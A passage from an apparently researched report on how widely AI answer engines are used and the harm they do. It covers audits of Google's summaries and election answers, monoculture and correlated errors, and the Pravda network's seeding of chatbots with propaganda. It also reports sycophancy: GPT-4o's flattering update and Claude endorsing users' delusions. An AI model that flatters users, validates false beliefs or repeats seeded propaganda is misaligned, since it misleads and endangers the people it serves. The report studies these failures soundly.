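The figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode come from *I/O 2026*, by Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026). The Gemini figure comes from the October results of Google's parent company, Alphabet, as reported in Rijo's (2026) *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. OpenAI gave the ChatGPT figure at a press briefing, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from DoNews that cites Bloomberg. CTV News reports that ChatGPT had only 900 million weekly users in late February.

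Adding these numbers would count many people more than once. Plenty of people use both Google and ChatGPT, and Google has not disclosed how much the audiences of AI Overviews and AI Mode overlap, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. OpenAI also counts weekly rather than monthly users. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a month appears in its figure only about one week in four, so ChatGPT's monthly audience is probably well above 1.2 billion.

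User counts don't show how much people use a service. OpenAI's Adam Fry said ChatGPT gets about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). Google handles more than five trillion searches a year (Search Engine Land, *Google AI Overviews*). A fifth of that would be about a trillion queries a year, or 16 a week for each of ChatGPT's weekly users.

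That comparison is rough. *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and that traffic data give a different result. This count also leaves out factual questions that ChatGPT answers from its training alone.

According to EconoTimes, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people found that 49% of US adults had used a chatbot by February 2026 and 24% used one daily. McQue reports that about 42% of chatbot users said they used them to search for information. That works out to about a fifth of all US adults.

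Most users have free accounts, which may run weaker models than the ones companies advertise. Only about 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay. Rijo reports that Google limited free Gemini accounts to a light model, Flash-Lite, in October 2026. An audit of a company's best model may therefore underestimate how many errors most people see.

### Summaries that nobody asked for

Unlike people who open ChatGPT, most people who see an AI Overview didn't choose to ask a chatbot. They typed a search, and Google decided to put a summary above the results. AI Overviews therefore reach people who distrust chatbots and would never open one, as well as people who don't realise that a model wrote the text.

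It isn't clear which audience is more at risk. People who choose to use a chatbot may trust it more and ask it about more personal matters. People who get a summary by default may trust it because it appears in a search engine they have used for twenty years, but they can also scroll past it to the ordinary results just below. The 2.5 billion figure is therefore better evidence of how many people see AI summaries than of how many rely on them.

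Röttger and colleagues propose defining reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. Default summaries also complicate this definition, because people who search Google may not count, since they don't knowingly send their request to a model. Whether they count would matter under any law that uses audience size to decide which services have extra duties, as the European Union's rules for large online platforms do.

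### How often do people check?

Pew also examined 68,879 Google searches from March 2025, and recreated the results pages in April to see which ones had an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% without one. As EconoTimes points out, this doesn't establish that the summaries caused the difference. Google may be more likely to show a summary when one sentence can answer the question, and people might not have clicked on anything then anyway.

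Clicks are also an imperfect measure of how often people check a summary. Some people click because they want to buy something or read more, and others compare the summary with the snippets below it without clicking. But in about nine out of ten visits with a summary, people didn't open any of the ordinary results. If the summary was wrong and the snippets didn't show the error, most of these people had little chance of finding out.

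Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments measure acceptance better than clicks do, but the participants had no links to check. Nobody has yet recorded whether people who see a wrong summary in an ordinary search believe it.

### An audit of Google's summaries

In April 2026, the New York Times published an audit of Google's AI Overviews by the AI start-up Oumi. Oumi tested 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI developed to test models. It ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the summaries, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

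Over the same period, Google's links became less useful for checking the answers. The linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. Although accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to 40% (0.91 × 0.44).

Some of the sources were also weak. Facebook was the second most common of the 5,380 sources Google cited, and Reddit was the fourth. But Facebook appeared in 7% of incorrect answers and 5% of correct ones, so it can't explain many of the errors. Google now lets website owners keep their pages out of its AI features, so the mix of sources could get worse if many careful publishers opt out.

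Google told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes of its own and doesn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder adds several other problems:

- OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had already got wrong, which makes the test harder than everyday use.
- Oumi used its own AI model to check the answers, and that model can make mistakes too.
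- Google may give different summaries for identical searches made seconds apart.

The 9% figure is probably too high for everyday factual searches, because the test questions were chosen for being hard. But it could be too low for many questions about health or money, which depend on details that the user may leave out, as users did in Bean and colleagues' medical study. SimpleQA questions have one short, definite answer. The improvement between the two rounds is more reliable than either figure, because the same weaknesses affected both rounds. Newer models probably do better still, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3 in another test.

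### Answers about news and voting

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

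The 20% figure is more comparable to Oumi's measurement than the 45% figure, which includes accurate answers with missing or misleading sources. News questions are also harder than trivia because the right answer may have changed recently. The broadcasters have an interest in the result because AI answers compete with them for readers. The models they tested are now more than a year old.

A wrong answer about voting can keep someone from casting a valid vote. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, AI Overviews and AI Mode. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that by late October the researchers had analysed 151,872 answers to common voter questions across 63 races. The answers had about ten citations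 each, far more than most voters would open.

In data from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics, such as how and when to register, were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of all these answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting. In one such answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

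Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's information was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. McQue reports that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

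A chatbot with a lower error rate can still mislead more people if it has more users. In Pew's survey, 44% of US adults reported using ChatGPT and 6% reported using Claude. If every user of each chatbot asked it one voting question, about 44 of every 1,000 adults would get a wrong or outdated answer from ChatGPT, and about 20 would get one from Claude.

Other tests before the same election produced higher figures, partly because they counted different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that nearly a third of the answers in one study were incomplete or outdated, but an incomplete answer may contain nothing false. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found error rates as high as 48%. That is the highest rate, not the average, and each guide contains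 many facts that could be wrong. If a guide contained ten facts and each had an independent 6% chance of being wrong, 46% of guides would contain at least one error.

### How many wrong answers an hour?

Oumi's audit led to some alarming estimates of how many wrong answers Google gives. Search Engine Land puts it at tens of millions an hour. One version of the calculation multiplies five trillion searches a year by a 10% error rate, then divides by the 8,760 hours in a year:

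5,000,000,000,000 × 0.10 / 8,760 ≈ 57 million wrong answers an hour

Oumi's actual error rate of 9% gives 51 million. Both figures assume that every search produces an AI summary and that the summaries are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA.

The assumption about summaries is clearly false. Many people search only to reach a website they already know, such as their bank's. In Pew's sample from March 2025, about 18% of searches produced a summary, although the share has probably risen since. The table shows the number of wrong answers an hour for different shares of searches, using Oumi's error rate and an invented rate of 3% in case everyday questions are easier:

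| Share of searches with a summary | 9% wrong | 3% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 17 million |
| 50% | 26 million | 8.6 million |
| 18% | 9.2 million | 3.1 million |

The 57 million figure is therefore probably several times too high, but even the lowest figure in the table comes to about 74 million wrong answers a day. Google's search queries are growing at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), so five trillion searches may now be an underestimate.

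The table counts wrong answers, not people misled, because some readers ignore the summary, already know the answer or notice the mistake. It gives only the N × e part of the expected-harm formula, where N is the number of summaries, not people.

### What would ordinary search have got wrong?

The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary results. Suppose that 18% of searches produce a summary and 9% of the summaries are wrong. If people would have gotten a wrong answer from the ordinary results 7% of the time, the summaries add about two million wrong answers an hour. If they would have gotten one 12% of the time, the summaries prevent about three million an hour.

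Some of the errors in the audit would probably have happened even without an answer engine. Google gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. It cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information, so someone who read those pages might have got the year wrong too.

Other errors came from the model rather than its sources. Google found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but stated in its summary that there was no record of his induction. Anyone who opened the page and looked for his name would have got the right answer. An auditor could estimate marginal risk much better by separating mistakes already in the sources from mistakes the model added.

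Voters who ask a chatbot about a deadline could often have found the correct date on an official page, so a wrong answer is more likely to cause harm that would not have happened otherwise. But some voters would have asked a friend or relied on memory, and others would not have looked at all. News has no simple baseline either, because newspapers make mistakes and readers misremember what they read. A fair comparison would give some people AI answers and others the original articles, then test what both groups believed.

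The experiments on political research and car choices described earlier suggest that the difference between AI tools and ordinary search is often small on routine questions but large where the AI tool tends to fail. An answer engine could therefore have an average error rate close to that of ordinary search and still be much worse on a few subjects.

### Museum dates and drug doses

A count of wrong answers gives a wrong museum date the same weight as a wrong drug dose, even though the wrong dose could kill someone. A change to the system can therefore reduce the number of wrong answers and still do more harm.

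Suppose an answer engine gets a million questions, 990,000 about trivia and 10,000 about drug doses. It gets 10% of the trivia and 1% of the doses wrong, which makes 99,000 wrong trivia answers and 100 wrong doses. An update then halves the trivia error rate to 5% but raises the dose error rate to 3%. The total number of wrong answers falls from 99,100 to 49,800, so an assessor who looked only at the total would approve the update, even though the number of wrong doses triples to 300.

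## When do errors spread through a population instead of cancelling out?

Errors spread when people copy one another or rely on the same source, whereas independent errors tend to cancel out when people pool their judgments, as in a vote. An answer engine is a shared source for millions of people, and websites and other AI systems can copy its answers.

### How a cascade starts

An information cascade happens when people follow those before them and ignore their own evidence, so an early mistake can spread. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons perfectly.

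In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose they are farmers considering a new kind of corn. Each farmer has some private evidence, such as a trial in one field, which points the right way with probability p. Farmers can see what everyone before them chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. If the corn is good and p is 60%, the sequence goes like this:

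1. The first farmer has only the field trial to go on, and so plants the corn with probability 0.6.
2. The second farmer can infer the first farmer's evidence from the first farmer's choice. If the second farmer's own evidence agrees with it, the second farmer makes the same choice. If the two conflict, they cancel out and the second farmer tosses a coin.
3. If the first two farmers chose differently, the third is back in the first farmer's position. If they chose the same, the third farmer copies them, because their matching choices slightly outweigh one contrary trial. That choice reveals nothing about the third farmer's own evidence, so the fourth farmer faces the same situation and copies too, as does everyone after that.

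A correct cascade starts after two farmers if both have correct evidence (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), or if only the first does and the coin favors the correct choice (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12). The total is 0.48. By the same reasoning, a wrong cascade starts with probability 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28. In the remaining 0.24 of cases, no cascade has started, and the process repeats with the next two farmers. About 37% of cascades are therefore wrong (0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28)).

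A farmer who ignored everyone else would be wrong 40% of the time, so copying hardly helps, however many farmers there are. A thousand farmers have a thousand pieces of evidence between them, but their choices usually reflect only the first few. Better evidence reduces the problem, but even when each farmer's own evidence is right 75% of the time, about 19% of cascades are still wrong.

If 101 farmers voted on their own evidence instead, without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and a very large one is almost certain to.

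The cascade model depends on people seeing one another's choices but not the reasons for them. If farmers could see one another's trial results, a long enough run of contrary results would change their minds. People in the model also have only two choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by Lee that crowds generally settle on the right action if people can choose from a continuous range, such as how much of a field to plant.

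### What if everyone asks the same source?

Most chatbot users can't see what other users asked or did, so they are not in a cascade in this strict sense. What they have in common is the source. Suppose all 101 farmers ask an answer engine that is right 91% of the time, like Google's summaries in the trivia audit, and do what it recommends:

| How the farmers decide | Chance that a typical farmer is right | Chance that the majority is right |
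|---|---|---|
| Each uses only their own evidence | 60% | 98% |
| Each sees and learns from earlier choices | About 63% | About 63% |
| All follow the answer engine | 91% | 91% |

If each farmer is choosing only for their own farm, the answer engine is a big improvement. On average, about nine farmers plant the wrong corn instead of 40, although all 101 are wrong in 9% of cases and none are wrong in the rest. But if the farmers are voting on a decision that binds them all, the engine makes the group more than four times as likely to get it wrong. Juries, elections and scientific fields also rely on people judging separately.

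The group can lose accuracy even if few of its members use the answer engine. Suppose 21 farmers follow it and the other 80 vote on their own evidence. The majority is then right about 94% of the time, down from 98% when all 101 vote on their own evidence, even though each of the 21 is better informed than before. When the answer engine is wrong, all 21 vote the wrong way, and the other 80 outvote them only about 29% of the time.

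Researchers call shared reliance on one system "algorithmic monoculture". In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that firms ranking job applicants can make worse hires overall if they all switch to the same algorithm, even one that is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. Sharing an algorithm makes the firms all underrate the same people, so they lose the chance that one firm will spot a good applicant whom another has underrated.

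### Do different models make the same mistakes?

People could avoid a monoculture by using different AI models, but only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

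The overlap can be larger in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a group of models is worth:

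Effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The effective number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ (phi) is the average correlation between their errors. This is the reciprocal of the bracketed term in the variance formula. Kohli tested nine models from seven families and found a correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

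Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, so getting the same answer from several chatbots is weaker confirmation than it might seem. However, the task was to judge how one sentence relates to another, and Kohli deliberately included many cases on which people disagree. The "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority opinions.

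Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), whereas the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%. The models may also have given different wrong answers, which would be less likely to mislead a whole population in the same direction.

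Some kinds of mistake are much more widely shared than others. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of AI-written code, found that 55% of the software modules that models invented appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25% of the other things they invented. Choosing models for their differences can help a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten tests. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a test where the diverse groups also left more questions unanswered.

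Shared errors in models don't necessarily become shared errors in people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This measure exaggerates the overlap, since two models that answered "50%" every time would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro also examined 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's release. After adjusting for human forecasts becoming more accurate as events unfolded, Spiro found that they had not moved detectably towards the models' forecasts.

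That result is weak evidence of safety. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are skilled forecasters who did much better than the models. Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, people tended to misjudge the same subjects that models misjudge now, though this comparison covers only five question categories. If models mostly learned their biases from people, they add less risk than the raw correlation suggests.

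Researchers also disagree about how much harm a monoculture does. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20). But some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more choice of employer. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models, but overall welfare can stay high even when every firm rejects the same people.

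### When an AI answer becomes a source

Copying also happens between web pages and AI systems. Suppose ten pages give the year a museum opened, and six of them are right. An answer engine happens to rely on the other four and gives the wrong year, and five bloggers copy it. Nine of the 15 pages are now wrong, and any system that goes by the most common answer will repeat the mistake. As in a cascade, the new pages look like extra evidence, although they only repeat the engine's answer.

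Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes how deliberate falsehoods can spread. A false story fills fringe websites, other sites pick it up, and AI systems that summarise those sites reinforce it. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), an early audit by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, is the nearest thing to a measurement of this. It reports that leading chatbots repeated false stories from a network of fake local news sites in about a third of their answers. The sites used AI to write content, so the audit covers text that passed from one AI system to another.

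NewsGuard's audit doesn't cover the whole loop, because NewsGuard did not check whether the chatbots' answers led anyone to publish more false pages. The auditors also asked about stories they knew to be false, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet them. How quickly errors build up this way is still unknown.

### Can propagandists seed answer engines?

The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In early 2025 it had about 150 sites, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), written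 for NewsGuard, reports that by 2026 the network had nearly 300 active sites and had published 6.3 million articles in a year.

One false claim in their audit was that 450 Ukrainians die each month crossing the river Tisza to avoid military service. Eleven Pravda sites carried it, so someone counting sources would find eleven, all repeating the same invented figure. When the auditors asked Claude a question that assumed the claim was true, Claude confirmed the figure and cited one of these sites.

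In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, used some designed to get past safety filters, and did not properly separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. They ran their own test, putting each of 13 prompts to four chatbots several times.

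Three more audits followed in 2026. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims by a Russian group under EU sanctions, according to a Ukrainian news item (InternetUA, *Дослідження*, 2026). The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude and Mistral on subjects that mainstream news had barely covered (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). In the largest audit, Greene and Shapiro collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models (*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, 2026).

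| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers that supported or repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims, some widely debunked and some obscure | 5% |
| Demos, via InternetUA | Claims by one sanctioned group | About 17% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70%, including answers that added a warning |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine | Under 10% |

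Most of the difference probably comes from the questions. GDI chose subjects on which reliable information is scarce, known as data voids. For example, Russian state media reported that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Other outlets didn't cover this because, according to GDI, it hadn't happened. When GDI asked Mistral about it eight times, some answers stated the capture as fact, while others attributed it to Russia's defence ministry or found no evidence for it.

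GDI's 70% also includes answers that cast doubt on the claim. By its figures, about a third of Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's presented the claim as true. Those rates are still high, but they affect only users who ask about one of these obscure subjects. Greene and Shapiro's audit is a better guide to everyday use, and they found even less propaganda in answers to ordinary questions about Ukraine than in answers to questions based on Kremlin narratives.

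Alyukov and colleagues see data voids as an alternative explanation to grooming. They found that chatbots cited Pravda sites in 8% of answers, almost always in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. But a propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event, since reputable journalists have no reason to write about a battle that never took place. A campaign could therefore supply the only account of events in a particular village, even if it failed to change what chatbots say about the war in general.

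Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites almost disappeared from its search results. But Claude still agreed with the false or contested claim in 13 of 34 answers, compared with 10 of 34 without the list, too small a difference to mean much. Marc Faddoul of the nonprofit AI Forensics told NewsGuard that articles exposing the Pravda network could make the problem worse by raising its sites in search results, because search engines rank pages higher when others link to them.

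### Who sees the false claims?

In 2024, Budak and colleagues argued in *Nature* that exposure to online misinformation is concentrated in a small group of people. If the same is true of answer engines, most users will rarely see propaganda, and the people who do may already believe it. Greene and Shapiro's low figure for ordinary questions fits this view.

Whether an AI assistant cites propaganda can depend more on the language of the question than on the user's interest in propaganda. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their Russian-language answers, 9.8% of their English ones and 4.0% of their Latvian ones. A Russian-speaking voter could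 therefore get these sources just by asking an election question in their own language.

The Pravda network made up only 1% of these citations. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, which the assistants rarely identified as such. The share did not rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how the assistants choose sources, not a coordinated campaign. They also found the answers generally factual, so an answer that cited a Russian source was often still accurate. The citation could still send voters to a site with false claims about other things.

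Greene and Shapiro found a similar gap in a separate audit of US voting information, where every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English. An average across all users would hide these errors, which mainly affect people who ask in a particular language.

### Can an accurate source stop a cascade?

An accurate public source can easily break a cascade, because so little evidence supports the cascade. A million farmers may have planted the wrong corn, but all except the first few were copying. Suppose the answer engine that is right 91% of the time publishes its answer after a cascade has begun. That answer is much more reliable than the two or so field trials behind the cascade, so a farmer who understands this will follow it. In 34% of cases, the answer turns a wrong cascade into a correct one, and in 6% it turns a correct cascade into a wrong one.

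Even weaker evidence can help if it keeps arriving. In one example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, private evidence is right 75% of the time and 81% of cascades are correct. If a public report no better than one person's evidence appears about once per thousand people, the share of correct cascades rises to 86%, and with ten such reports, to 98%. They suggest that something similar may have happened in Iowa, where farmers planted hybrid corn an average of nine years after first hearing of it. Many may have been copying their neighbours' refusal until better information arrived.

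Real people may give a large crowd more weight than it deserves, but AI models have talked people out of conspiracy theories in experiments, which suggests that a chatbot can sometimes correct even firmly held beliefs. It can do this only if its own answer doesn't come from the same cascade. An answer engine that is right 91% of the time on average may be wrong far more often when most of the pages it reads have copied one mistake.

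Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a vague public report can leave some people worse off if it comes before anyone has decided, because early choices then reveal less about people's own evidence. Their example is oat bran, which suddenly became popular after early reports that it lowered cholesterol. A later study contradicted those reports and ended the fad, and another found that oat bran was moderately effective.

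## What harm has been recorded from chatbots that only talk?

Lawsuits allege that conversations with ChatGPT contributed to suicides, a killing and deaths from bad medical advice. OpenAI's own estimates imply that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in their conversations with it. But we can't tell from the lawsuits how often such cases happen, or from the estimates whether the chatbot made anyone's situation worse. ChatGPT can also use tools, but nearly all the harms described here came, or allegedly came, from what a system told people.

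### How many ChatGPT users are in distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania, or unusually strong attachment to the chatbot. The company wrote detailed descriptions of each problem, had mental health experts review them, and looked for matches in real conversations. The Decoder converted the rates into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's audience at the time:

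| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users (October 2025) | People, at 1.2 billion users (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column uses the rates from 2025, though OpenAI warned that they might change. Some users are in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together.

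Rare problems are also hard to count. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of users who had no symptoms, the false alarms alone would exceed OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter method would miss too many real cases.

Even perfect counts would only measure how many users were in distress. Many of these people would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, so the harm it did depends on how it responded to them. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65%, but its post doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't work out how many bad responses remained.

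On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model followed the guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to the 1.2 million people. The right response is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

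### How often does Claude distort what users believe or do?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, came closer to measuring harm. It used AI models to analyze 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for the risk that Claude would distort the user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgments for them, or take over personal decisions.

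About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) posed a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. In some, Claude told users they were right to think they were under surveillance, and it treated technical glitches as proof. The other two risks were rarer, but each was severe in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some had acted on conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed. In another 0.018%, or about 270, users seemed to have acted against their own values. For example, some sent messages Claude had written for them and later said "it wasn't me".

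Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rates they found, about 76,000 of these would carry a severe risk of distorting beliefs. That daily volume is closer to ChatGPT's than Claude's. In the Pew survey described earlier, about a seventh as many US adults used Claude as used ChatGPT, and a seventh of the traffic would mean about 10,000 such conversations a day. One heavy user could account for several of them, so the number of people affected could be lower.

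The researchers think they undercounted actual harm, since someone who acts on bad advice may never come back to complain. But they had no comparison group, so they can't tell how many of these users would have believed or done the same things without Claude. Users with distorted beliefs most often sought Claude's agreement and built on it. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, a conversation that a human rated "moderate" could be rated "severe" and still be within one level.

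The rate varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use. The risk was higher among vulnerable users, and harm seemed to have happened in a larger share of their risky conversations.

Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which is a problem for any company that trains its models on user ratings.

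### The update that flattered everyone

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement. One rewarded the model during training for responses that users had given a thumbs-up. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

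OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the new version.

A small trial is also unlikely to reveal rare but serious harm. Suppose an update badly harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 users has about a 90% chance of missing the harm entirely, but a release to 500 million people would harm about 5,000 of them. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

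OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Everyone who used GPT-4o that weekend got the same flattering model, though not all 500 million ChatGPT users were active then. The errors were therefore correlated across users, and OpenAI could correct them for everyone at once.

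The episode shows that a single change can reach a huge audience before anyone notices the fault. How much harm the change did is unclear, because OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how many people made a worse decision as a result.

### Lawsuits over deaths

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to Courthouse News' *'Suicide coach'* (2025), they claim that ChatGPT first helped him with homework, then over several months came to encourage his suicide and gave him instructions. Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that these suits accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

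Another suit concerns the death of someone other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reports that her heirs allege ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. If the heirs are right, an assessor who counted only harm to users would have missed her death.

Most of these cases are still at an early stage. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by December 2026 a San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman, was overseeing 33 coordinated suits. The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

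Judge Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In April, a federal judge refused to halt a separate suit over the Soelberg and Adams deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both rulings are procedural, and neither decides whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

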